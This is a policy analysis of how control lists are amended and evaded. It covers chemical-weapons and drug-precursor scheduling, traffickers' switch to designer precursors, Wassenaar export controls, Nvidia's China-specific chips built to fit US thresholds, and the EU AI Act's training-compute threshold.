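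The drug conventions set no overall limit comparable to Article XV's 360 days, and the experts' assessment before the vote takes as long as the evidence requires. The 1961 convention compensates with provisional control, which lets the Commission require all parties to treat a substance as if it were already in Schedule I while the assessment is under way. The 1971 convention only requires governments to consider provisional measures, and UNODC describes no such step for precursors.

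The CWC has no provisional listing either. A temporary entry would have been somewhat useful in 2018, since laboratories had confirmed the Salisbury agent's identity by April and nobody had claimed a peaceful use for it. States could have required declarations of that one agent immediately and debated the 300 billion related chemicals later.

### Temporary scheduling in the United States

A national agency can move much faster than any treaty body. The US Controlled Substances Act allows the Drug Enforcement Administration to place an unlisted drug in Schedule I temporarily when it finds an imminent hazard to public safety. The agency must give 30 days' notice and inform the health department, but it considers only three of the eight factors that apply to a permanent listing: the drug's history and current pattern of abuse, the scale of that abuse, and the risk to public health. It can therefore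 act before anyone has studied the drug's pharmacology in detail.

The DEA announced on 29 December 2017 that it intended to place the whole fentanyl class in Schedule I, and it issued the order 39 days later, on 6 February 2018. The Novichok amendment took about 15 times as long, but it required persuading other governments, which the DEA did not have to do.

Temporary orders expire after two years, or three if the agency extends them while it works on a permanent listing. The government can issue these orders on thin evidence, but it must then complete a full assessment before the deadline or let the control lapse. Congress removed that pressure for the fentanyl class by repeatedly extending the order.

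A quick procedure also can't make up for a late start. In the spice case, the DEA listed XLR-11 ten months after federal agents had seized a batch of it, and most of that time passed before the 30-day notice period began. Under the CWC, the wait for someone to make a proposal was also longer than the formal timetable would suggest.

### The Wassenaar deadlock

The Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use exports decides everything by consensus. Any member can block a new entry indefinitely. The others can't outvote it or take the proposal to another body, as CWC members can, so there is no limit on how long adding an entry can take.

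Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments found it increasingly hard to add new technologies to the arrangement's lists. Several of them adopted national controls without waiting for agreement. Spain in 2023 and Britain and France in 2024 added quantum computers and some other advanced technologies to their national lists. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department imposed controls on quantum computers, advanced chipmaking equipment and other items. It waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls, which gave other governments a commercial reason to copy the American entries.

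These states could act alone because Wassenaar decisions are not binding. The deadlock was only partial, since members agreed on the 2025 changes. The EU adopted those changes in September 2026, so even items approved by consensus took months to reach European law.

National controls avoid the veto, but they apply only to exports from the countries that adopt them. Suppose five countries make a particular cooling system for quantum computers and three of them start to require licences. A buyer refused by those three can order from the other two, so the three countries' manufacturers lose a sale and the buyer still gets the equipment. If only those three make systems good enough for the buyer's purpose, the controls may work as well as a Wassenaar entry would. Governments acting outside the arrangement therefore have to know who else makes an item and persuade those countries to adopt matching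 wording at roughly the same time, which is much of the work the consensus process was supposed to do for them.

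## How traffickers replace listed drug precursors and how regulators respond

Delays in amending a list matter most when people are trying to stay ahead of it, as traffickers do with drug precursors. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) has documented the same cycle several times. Governments list a precursor, traffickers divert less of it from lawful trade, police begin to find an unlisted substitute, and governments eventually list the substitute too.

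Many precursors are ordinary industrial chemicals that traffickers divert from lawful trade. INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025), its report for 2024, finds that such diversion has become rare for several listed precursors of amphetamine and MDMA (ecstasy) that industry still uses. Traffickers have turned to designer precursors, which are made specifically to evade the controls and are close chemical relatives of controlled precursors. These usually have no recognised lawful use, so traffickers buy them from suppliers, increasingly through ordinary websites, rather than diverting them from lawful trade.

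Amphetamine precursors have gone through the cycle more than once. Since 2014 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs has gradually listed three substitutes for two older precursors, and traffickers have largely abandoned all three. For one of them, the largest quantity any country seized in 2023 was almost 170 kilograms. That year eight countries seized nearly 56 tonnes of the still unlisted chemicals that had replaced the three substitutes.

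Traffickers also go back to old chemicals. Global seizures of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which many cold remedies contain, declined between 2012 and 2022, but in 2023 they jumped to over 15 tonnes, more than in the previous two years combined. Part of the problem is that the 1988 convention's tables list these two chemicals but do not cover finished medicines made with them. In one case, a Romanian company supplied such medicines to a criminal group that made at least 4.7 tonnes of methamphetamine. Romania's official estimate of its yearly need for raw ephedrine had risen from 1 tonne in 2021 to over 8 tonnes in 2022, possibly because of that company. It fell to zero after police broke up the group. Exporting countries use these estimates to spot suspicious orders, so an inflated estimate can make an illicit order look normal.

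### What the incident counts measure

Police and regulators report seizures and suspicious shipments to one another through an online INCB system. Between November 2023 and November 2024, they reported more than 500 incidents involving 147 substances, only 18 of which (12 per cent) were under international control. Another 38 were on INCB's watch list of unlisted chemicals, 76 were on neither list, and 14 were cutting agents and fillers. These published categories add up to 146, not 147. INCB's February 2026 announcement of its next annual report doesn't include an equivalent share.

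The 12 per cent figure counts kinds of substance, so a chemical found in one incident counts as much as one found in fifty. Many unlisted chemicals in illicit laboratories are common acids and solvents, which traffickers would need whatever the tables contained. Some of the others were among 18 chemicals whose listing took effect a month after the count closed. The tables name only a small part of what traffickers use, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the rest they chose because it was unlisted.

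Reporting is also patchy. Only 81 of the convention's 191 member states sent INCB their annual data for 2023 by the deadline, and 115 governments had reported by November 2024. Just 33 governments explained how traffickers had diverted or manufactured the chemicals. These gaps slow listing, because much of INCB's evidence that traffickers frequently use a chemical comes from governments' reports.

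### One MDMA precursor and its replacement

In March 2019 the Commission voted to list three designer precursors, two of them for MDMA. Governments had known for many years of incidents involving all three. INCB's president at the time, Viroj Sumyai, described them as "made specifically to circumvent existing precursor controls", according to the UN Information Service (2019).

INCB's report for 2022 compares one of the two MDMA precursors with a closely related chemical that the Commission had not listed. Neither chemical has any known lawful use. The table adds figures from INCB's report for 2024.

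| Year | The precursor listed in 2019 | Its unlisted relative |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Listing takes effect in November | No seizures reported |
| 2021 | China adds national controls | First seizures appear |
| 2022 | Seizures continue to decline | Seizures rise sharply |
| 2023 | Under 2.5 tonnes seized, including the other MDMA precursor listed in 2019 | Over 42 tonnes seized |
| 2024, to October | No seizures reported | 20 incidents, over 7 tonnes |

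The 2023 figures come from governments' annual returns. The others come from the incident system, which receives fewer reports, so the last two rows don't show that trafficking in the relative collapsed in 2024. The Commission voted to list the relative in March 2024, and the listing took effect that December, five years after the first listing.

Online interest moved in the same direction. INCB's yearly counts of internet search records for the two chemicals were fairly stable before the 2019 listing took effect. Afterwards, the count for the unlisted relative grew much faster than that for the listed precursor, and it rose further after China controlled the listed precursor in the second half of 2021.

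The timing suggests that traffickers follow the lists and react to them, but the search data don't show who was searching. Officials such as customs analysts may also add to the count, and a new listing gives them a reason to look up related chemicals. INCB also leaves unclear whether a "search record" is a query someone typed or a page a search returned. It counted by chemical registry number, which sellers increasingly put in their advertisements, so if the records are pages, they measure sellers' marketing more than buyers' interest. In either case, they don't show whether anyone bought anything.

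The seizures are better evidence that traffickers switched. They depend partly on where police look, but a change in industrial demand can't explain them, since industry has no known use for either chemical.

Few governments follow up online advertisements, though they could learn more by doing so. According to INCB, many officials may assume that the advertisements are scams. During an international operation in 2021, investigators often could not prove that a buyer or seller knew the chemical was meant for drugs. Still, investigations have sometimes succeeded, as in 2018, when nearly 10 tonnes of a heroin precursor were seized in India. When websites just removed suspicious advertisements, some reappeared on sites that did not cooperate with the authorities.

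### From single chemicals to groups

INCB has to show frequent use when it assesses a chemical under Article 12 of the 1988 convention, so it must wait for seizures and collect reports of them. Its report for 2023 mentions Operation Backup, which supported an assessment of chemicals used to make amphetamine-type stimulants.

The Commission voted on 19 March 2024, and the listing took effect on 3 December. The notice that starts the 180-day wait must therefore have gone out about 11 weeks after the vote. In the meantime, INCB can ask governments to apply controls voluntarily, as it did in 2019.

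INCB has to repeat this process whenever traffickers switch to a chemical closely related to a listed one. In March 2022 the Commission therefore adopted resolution 65/3, which supports controlling related chemicals as a group. INCB describes this as listing chemicals that are closely related to a controlled precursor and that traffickers can readily convert into it or use in its place. The resolution lets governments decide whether to adopt group controls, and in its report for 2024 INCB was still urging them to consider doing so.

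The Commission applied the idea internationally in its 2024 vote. It listed two fentanyl precursors and 16 designer precursors from two series of close relatives, raising the number of internationally controlled chemicals from 33 to 51. The 16 included relatives that police had rarely or never seized, so the Commission did not wait for traffickers to adopt each one. It also accepted INCB's proposal to list the relatives in a footnote to the chemical they derive from.

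However, the footnotes still name each chemical, so they are not true family entries. China's national controls do cover every member of both series, including any that nobody has named. Canada similarly extended one of its existing entries to the chemical's derivatives and analogues. If a manufacturer produced an unlisted member of either series, trading it without permission would already be illegal in China, but international controls would not apply until the Commission voted again.

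China's wording may matter more in practice than the Commission's. When governments reported the origin of the designer precursors they seized in 2024, they named China, including Hong Kong. A broad Chinese entry restricts the chemicals where manufacturers make or ship them, whereas an international entry depends on the laws of many importing countries.

Broad entries also do less harm for designer precursors than for the fentanyl class, which may include useful medicines, because none of the 16 designer precursors has a known lawful use or a regular trade. For precursors that industry buys in large volumes, a group entry could burden many lawful companies. According to *Les précurseurs chimiques de drogues* (Obradovic and Voisin, 2025), a review for France's drug observatory, the European Commission and INCB are both still debating whether to list precursors by group instead of by name.

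The European Union also acted before the international listing took effect, controlling most of the chemicals in the two series six months earlier, from June 2024. The same regulation covered another MDMA designer precursor, which Dutch authorities had first seized only 16 months earlier.

In 2025 the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) carried out the first EU-level assessments of precursors. They led to controls on nine more chemicals from 18 September 2026, with a four-month transition period for industry (EUDA, 2026). The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) supports the Commission's proposal to replace the EU's two existing precursor regulations with a single new one.

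### Monitoring chemicals without listing them

INCB also keeps a watch list of chemicals that the convention doesn't control but that traffickers are known to use. The list's extended definitions cover common derivatives and other related chemicals that traffickers can convert into a listed precursor, so the list works somewhat like a set of family entries without legal force. In 2024 INCB sent national authorities the names of specific chemicals that fit those definitions. It also marks chemicals with no recognised lawful use, which officials can treat with suspicion wherever they find them.

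INCB can update the watch list without a vote or a 180-day wait. In 2024 it added frequently seen precursors of newly controlled drugs and of new psychoactive substances, along with common cutting agents. A 2025 INCB presentation also lists nitazene precursors among the latest additions.

Only governments can see the watch list, as INCB's *Supporting Governments' efforts to prevent chemicals and equipment from being diverted* explains. Secrecy makes it harder for traffickers to use the list as a catalogue of substitutes, but it also makes chemical companies depend on their governments to tell them which orders to worry about.

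Since October 2022, governments have been able to notify one another of planned exports of unlisted chemicals through a voluntary system called PEN Online Light. It is modeled on the system they use for listed precursors.

| | Listed precursors | Unlisted chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Period | One year to November 2024 | October 2022 to November 2024 |
| Notices sent | About 34,400 | Almost 1,700 |
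| Exporting countries and territories | 65 | 15 |
| Share that importing governments objected to | 8 per cent | About 13 per cent |

At those rates, governments sent about one voluntary notice for every 40 notices about listed precursors. The higher objection rate for voluntary notices suggests that they give importing governments useful information, although most objections to listed precursors were administrative, and some of the objections to voluntary notices may be too. Three common chemicals with wide lawful uses account for most of the voluntary notices and most of the objections to them. Exporting governments can give notice only of shipments they know about, so a designer precursor hidden under a false label never appears in the system.

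The incident-sharing system is more useful for new substitutes, because police who receive a report can look for the same chemical or supplier in their own country before the Commission acts. INCB credits the system with early warning of several chemicals that the Commission later listed. By November 2024 it had more than 700 users from 130 countries and territories, who had reported over 4,800 incidents since it began in 2012.

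What authorities can do when they find an unlisted chemical depends on national law. INCB knows of about 50 countries that control at least one chemical outside the international tables, but 66 governments have reported seizing such chemicals. Traffickers try to exploit the differences between national lists. The EU has reduced this problem with a catch-all clause, which France now uses. According to Obradovic and Voisin, the clause lets customs officers seize unlisted substances and lets the authorities penalise their diversion. Britain lengthened its list instead. The UK Government's *Circular 003/2026* (2026) announces controls on a wider set of precursors and extends criminal offences to them, so that police can act against people who import, make or supply them.

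### Whether listing only moves the problem

The argument that listing a precursor merely makes traffickers switch to unlisted chemicals rests mainly on the quantities seized. In 2023, police seized at least 16 times as much of the unlisted MDMA precursor as of the two that the Commission had listed in 2019. Obradovic and Voisin report that average precursor seizures in the EU tripled in ten years, reaching 178 tonnes in 2023. Buyers do not seem to have run short of drugs: EUDA's *Drug supply, production and precursors* (2026) finds that availability in the EU remains high for every type of drug. INCB conceded in its report for 2018 that the international framework could not deal adequately with unlisted chemicals, including designer precursors.

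Listing has not stopped production, but we can't tell from these figures how much traffickers would have produced without it. Seizures may also rise because police are looking harder, and one or two very large shipments can make up most of a year's total. Two seizures of the MDMA precursor, 11.5 tonnes in Germany and 13 tonnes in Hungary, made up more than half of the 2023 total.

The evidence that listing gives authorities grounds to act is more direct. In March 2025 governments used the notification system for listed precursors to stop 3 tonnes of a fentanyl precursor, according to the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026). INCB estimates that the shipment could have produced at least 1.4 tonnes of fentanyl. The chemical had been under international control only since December 2024. Before then, an exporting country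 would have had no duty under the convention to give notice of the shipment, and the importing country might not have known it was coming.

Listing a precursor lets governments use the notification system to stop suspicious shipments, but the system can fail when officials trust the wrong document. In January 2024 France gave notice of a shipment of half a tonne each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine to Libya. The Libyan authorities found that the import permit was forged and objected in time, but French officials had already released the goods after receiving an email that appeared to come from Libya's health ministry. The shipment never reached Libya, and INCB believes someone diverted it within the EU.

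It is harder to establish whether listing raises traffickers' costs. They have to spend money and effort finding a new supplier, adapting their production and sometimes concealing the goods. Smugglers labelled some shipments of the unlisted MDMA precursor as "non-dairy creamer" or electronics and sent them through small logistics companies in Germany. But traffickers willing to risk 13 tonnes in one shipment were evidently not short of supply. To measure the cost, researchers would need to know what traffickers pay for precursors before and after a listing, which they can't learn from seizure records.

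Both readings fit the MDMA case. The 2019 listing nearly ended the use of the chemicals it named, and more than a year passed before police began to seize the relative. The listing may have disrupted traffickers during that time, or they may have been using up old stock or shipping the relative undetected. The relative then remained outside international control for about another three years. If the Commission had also listed it in 2019, traffickers would have had to find a more distant substitute, which might have been more expensive, harder to use, or just as good.

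The 2024 group listing tests that approach, but the early results are weak evidence of whether it works. INCB reported that it had seen no new substitute for the amphetamine precursors in the two series, whereas substitutes had appeared when governments tightened controls in the past. Its information ran only to 1 November 2024, when China's controls on those chemicals were two months old and the international listing had not yet taken effect.

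## How chip makers design products to fit export-control thresholds

A chip maker can get around export controls by reducing a chip's performance, whereas traffickers get around a list of precursors by switching to another chemical. US export rules for AI chips set technical thresholds, such as a level of processing performance, above which an exporter needs a licence. Engineers can calculate whether a chip will exceed a threshold before anyone builds it, and they can cheaply lower its rating by switching off part of the circuit or slowing its connections.

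Buyers pay more for higher performance, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to build chips as close to a published export limit as they safely can. If officials refuse exports of chips rated 4,800 or more, a chip rated 4,790 is just as legal to export as one rated 3,000 and is worth more to a foreign customer. Officials could keep the limit secret so that manufacturers couldn't design to it, but exporters would then have no way of knowing when they needed a licence.

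### Computer limits in the 1990s

Earlier US thresholds had the opposite problem, because ordinary products came to exceed them. In the 1990s the government based computer export licensing on a speed score, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1996 the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia was 7,000. In 1999 Apple advertised its new Power Mac G4 desktop as fast enough to count as a supercomputer under the export rules. Officials raised the limit repeatedly, and it reached 190,000 in 2002.

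The government later changed the unit of measurement but still had to raise the limit. According to a company's comment that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) published with its AI chip rule, the limit for whole computers was about to rise from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops, the newer unit. Another comment describes the policy behind these increases as a "sliding scale" intended to keep the United States a couple of generations ahead. The Biden administration wanted as large a lead as possible, so it did not plan to raise its limits for AI chips as the technology improved.

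### The October 2022 rule

On 7 October 2022, the bureau began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Link speed matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave the processors idle. Nvidia's A100, a widely used training chip, met both conditions.

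A manufacturer could avoid the rule by designing a chip that failed to meet one of the conditions. Nvidia kept the A100's processing performance the same, cut its link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the result in China as the A800. It made the H800 by slowing the links of its faster H100 in the same way.

The A800 became public in November 2022, a month after the rule, and the H800 followed in March 2023. Nvidia had known about similar limits since August 2022, when a government letter set them and required licences for the A100 and H100.

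### Performance density and a lower tier

The bureau replaced the thresholds on 17 October 2023. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that the new rule dropped the link test, "the same parameter around which Nvidia had designed its China-specific chips". The A800 and H800 had kept their processing performance, so both now needed licences. In place of link speed, the bureau added a measure of how much performance a chip packs into its area. The two formulas are:

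- Total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed
- Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres

If a chip handles numbers of several lengths, the exporter uses the length that gives the highest TPP. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Its silicon measures about 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04.

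The TPP formula is close to the 2022 one, but companies had complained that "operations" had no consistent meaning. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third could be counted as one operation or two, and the 2023 rule counts it as two.

For data-centre chips going to China, the rule created three outcomes:

| Outcome | TPP and density |
|---|---|
| Full licence, usually refused | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more |
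| Advance notice and a 25-day review | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP from 1,600 to below 4,800 with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |
| No licence under this rule | Anything lower |

The A100 exceeds both limits for a full licence, with a TPP of 4,992 against 4,800 and a density of 6.04 against 5.92.

CSET suggests that officials worried about buyers training large models on many weaker chips, each with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800. Lowering the TPP limit to 1,600 for all chips would have covered discontinued products and gaming chips that the government did not want to control. Performance density helps to separate new, efficient designs from old ones. Chips that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres need no licence below a TPP of 4,800, and above it they need only the advance notice.

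The middle tier is a buffer for chips that, in the bureau's view, a well-resourced buyer could still use to train large AI systems. The exporter files a notice before the first shipment under a purchase order, and government agencies have 25 days to object.

### The H20

Nvidia designed its next data-centre chip for China, the H20, to fall below the buffer. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 2,368, 1.3 per cent under the limit of 2,400. Its silicon measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. Under the 2023 rule, Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence or a notice.

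Press reports described the H20 within a month of the rule, and distributors were taking orders by early 2024. Nvidia also made a slower version of its RTX 4090 gaming chip for China, called the RTX 4090 D.

| Rule | Product for China | What Nvidia reduced | Time after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A800 | Link speed | About 1 month |
| October 2022 | H800 | Link speed | About 5 months |
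| October 2023 | RTX 4090 D | Processing | About 10 weeks |
| October 2023 | H20 | Processing | Under 1 month to first reports, 3 to 4 months to first orders |

The government took much longer to respond to these products than Nvidia took to design them. The A800 was sold for about a year before the 2023 rule, and the H20 for more than a year before the government acted against it.

The April 2025 letter that required a licence for the H20 also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, neither of which the 2023 rule had limited. Three months later the administration reversed course and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*), and neither decision changed a threshold.

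### Sales to China in late 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with nearly seven times the H20's TPP, in return for a 25 per cent payment to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now review applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

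The bureau fitted these limits to existing chips, and the rule names two, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by a data-centre contractor, calculates their TPPs as 15,832 and 20,800, which puts the AMD chip only 1 per cent under the limit. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, defended the change by saying that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. This approach is closer to the sliding scale of the 1990s than to the policy of 2022.

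Applicants also have to meet conditions that have nothing to do with speed:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and exports to China must not delay American orders.
- The total performance of the chips exported to China may be no more than half of what the company has shipped to US customers in the same model.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the country.
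- The buyer must have security measures and must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China. By default, the bureau still refuses sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Nvidia's supplier makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States first, and the government collects its 25 per cent as an import tariff.

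A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting chips in third countries. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. At Introl's figure for the H200, 758 of those chips are enough to exceed that threshold.

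An operator could stay under that limit by dividing its chips among several buildings, so the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one. On the day the rule took effect, the law firm Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to check whether the rule might count those sites together, and to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, and it shows how soon a published limit starts to affect business decisions.

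Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume, without explaining why. Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong.

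### Legal compliance and the purpose of the rule

Nvidia and US officials mostly agree on the facts. CSET describes the 2022 and 2023 chips as "legally developed", and selling them was not smuggling. When Nvidia announced the A800, it said the chip met the government's clear test for reduced export control and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit.

The companies' case rests on legal certainty. The government chose the limits, published them and invited comments, so officials could have written the rule to cover a fast chip with slow links if they thought it was dangerous. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, objected to the controls more broadly. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country".

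Officials judged the chips by what buyers could do with them. The bureau believed that chips designed to the 2022 limits could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", and said it had to tighten the rule because such chips were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular cut-off and the chip still enabled China to do AI, she would control it the very next day. Her department nevertheless did not restrict the H20 during the rest of her term.

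The bureau's reply to one public comment supports the companies' case. The commenter argued that exporters' sophisticated compliance programmes reduced the need for more controls. The bureau answered that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written" and can't replace regulation. If officials expect companies only to follow the text, they have to accept that companies will design products to fit it, and correct the text when the results are bad.

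Whether a product is boundary-gaming depends on how much worrying capability its maker gave up to get under the threshold. Nvidia gave up very little with the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and differed only in its slower links to other chips, so the officials' complaint is strong.

The H20 is a harder case because it was largely consistent with the aim of the 2023 rule but undermined one that the government adopted later. The 2023 rule was mainly about training, and the H20's TPP is about 15 per cent of the H100's, a large disadvantage for training. But Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, which made it a good chip for running trained models, because memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can do that. By 2025, running models had become a larger part of officials' concerns, as the April letter's reference to memory speed suggests.

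### Adding more parameters

A second measure can make a rule easier or harder to avoid, depending on how the drafters combine it with the first. The 2022 rule covered only chips that had both high performance and fast links, so a manufacturer could avoid it by giving up whichever was easier to lose. For Nvidia, that was link speed. If a rule covers any chip that exceeds either limit, the manufacturer has to stay within both.

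The 2023 rule more often joined its criteria with "or", so that meeting one was enough for a chip to be controlled. This is one reason the H20 lost so much more performance than the A800. But the rule set no limits on memory or link speed, and the H20 was strong in both. Engineers can improve whatever a rule leaves out, so each new parameter helps only until they find another way to get the same result.

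Extra parameters also make a rule harder to apply. One commenter told the bureau that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule, and that smaller companies would either unknowingly break it or refuse legitimate sales to be safe. The bureau disagreed but simplified the text. Density added another difficulty, because manufacturers don't always publish the area of their silicon. CSET checked more than 100 chips against the 2023 limits and could not calculate the density of some of them for this reason.

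The data-centre criterion relies partly on judgement. Officials and lawyers look for features such as a high-bandwidth connector and read the company's press releases and data sheets. This makes it harder to disguise a data-centre product as a gaming chip, but it also means an exporter can't determine by calculation alone whether a chip meets the criterion.

CSET notes that foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, lack the technology to check a customer's design files for TPP and density, so they mostly rely on what the customer tells them. The bureau later told foundries to presume that certain advanced chips need a full licence unless someone shows otherwise. According to ArentFox Schiff, an approved or authorised designer can overturn the presumption by attesting that the chip is below the limits, and some manufacturers can do so by attesting to its transistor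 count. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for designers without that status. The presumption guards against false declarations but does little about chips that really are below the limits.

### Buffer tiers

A buffer tier forces a manufacturer to give up more performance to escape the controls entirely. If a manufacturer slowed the A100 by 5 per cent without changing its size, its TPP would fall to about 4,742 and its density to about 5.74, both just under the limits for a full licence. If those were the only limits, that small reduction would be enough to escape the controls. Under the 2023 rule, the slower chip falls into the buffer, and officials have 25 days to object to its export. To get below the buffer as well, the manufacturer has to cut the TPP to under 2,400, less than half the original.

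Nvidia's products fit this pattern. Gaming chips have no buffer below 4,800, and Nvidia needed to cut the RTX 4090's TPP by only about a tenth to sell a version in China freely. For data-centre chips the buffer goes down to 2,400 or lower, and the H20 is just beneath it. Nvidia still designed a chip to fit the limit, but the buffer lowered that limit enough to make the chip much weaker at training. This is good evidence that a buffer makes chip makers give up more performance to avoid the controls, although it comes from one company and one rule.

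Companies whose products fall inside a buffer face less predictable rules than they would under a simple limit. CSET observed that nobody knew what standard officials would apply when they reviewed a notice. That uncertainty gives manufacturers another reason to design products that fall below the buffer, where no notice is required. Officials may therefore receive few notices about the new designs the buffer was meant to reveal.

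### Discretionary licensing

Officials who decide case by case can consider everything about a chip and its buyer, so a manufacturer has no fixed number to aim for. The H20 letter is an example because it applied to a chip that met every published limit.

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter the letter arrived, and the letter led it to record a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. If manufacturers expect such letters, they may stop designing chips to fall just under the threshold, but they may also stay well below it or give up lawful sales.

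Discretion also gives a manufacturer that can't satisfy a formula more reason to lobby the people who decide. AsiaOne reports that the January 2026 change followed months of lobbying by Huang. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who say that Kessler pressured staff to speed up approvals. If their account is right, a buyer's chances of approval depended partly on the priorities of the official in charge.

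The November 2026 rule keeps a published number, but *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (Wang, 2026) reports that it gives the Commerce Secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with computing above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also considers the bureau's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, so operators may be unsure whether what they did before the rule was legal.

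Companies have pressed the bureau for more certainty, sometimes successfully. The 2022 rule covered the chips in its own entries and any other item on the control list that matched their performance. Commenters complained that many exporters might find the second part impossible to apply, and in 2023 the bureau replaced it with additions to nine named entries. Exporters can look those up, but if the bureau has overlooked a product type, the rule doesn't cover it until the bureau adds another entry.

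### Requiring sales at home

The January 2026 rule has a different safeguard against products made for a threshold: it limits exports of a chip to China to half of that model's US sales. If a company has sold 400,000 units to US customers, it can apply to send up to 200,000 to China. A chip designed only for China has no US sales, so its limit is zero. Applicants must also explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch, which makes it harder to alter a chip for China and sell it under the same name.

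This removes most of the reason to design a special version, and unlike an open-ended review, it gives exporters conditions they can check in advance. But it works only where the government is willing to export a chip that Americans also buy, and the H200's TPP is more than three times the level at which the 2023 rule normally meant refusal. The safeguard has also barely been tested. A manufacturer might sell a slower model at home so that it qualifies for export, but the rule has so far covered only chips already on the market in January 2026, and Nvidia stopped shipping its own ten months later.

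## How training-compute thresholds sort AI models

The US chip rules limit how fast a piece of hardware can calculate. Several AI laws instead give developers extra duties when the total number of calculations used to train one model passes a fixed threshold. Engineers call this total "training compute" and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP).

### Why lawmakers count computation

Developers can estimate a model's training compute months before anyone can test the finished model. For the most common type of language model, the usual estimate is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, and the developer knows the number of parameters and tokens when it plans the run. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion operations, or 1.2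 × 10^25.

Training compute has also tended to rise with capability. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that the compute used to train frontier models grew about four- to fivefold a year over the past decade, and the models improved greatly over the same period. Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and most small companies without a separate test of size. A regulator can also check a developer's reported compute against its chips and electricity use.

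Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in ability, because ability also depends on the quality of the data and the training method, which compute thresholds don't measure.

### Article 51 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. Providers of any such model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

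Under Article 51, a model belongs to the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them, and its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will.

Article 52 lets the provider contest the classification by arguing in its notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to supply the evidence, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the upper tier.

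The Commission can also move a model up from below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex tells it what to consider:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results and other evidence of capability
- the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU

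A provider can request a reassessment six months after such a designation if it has new reasons.

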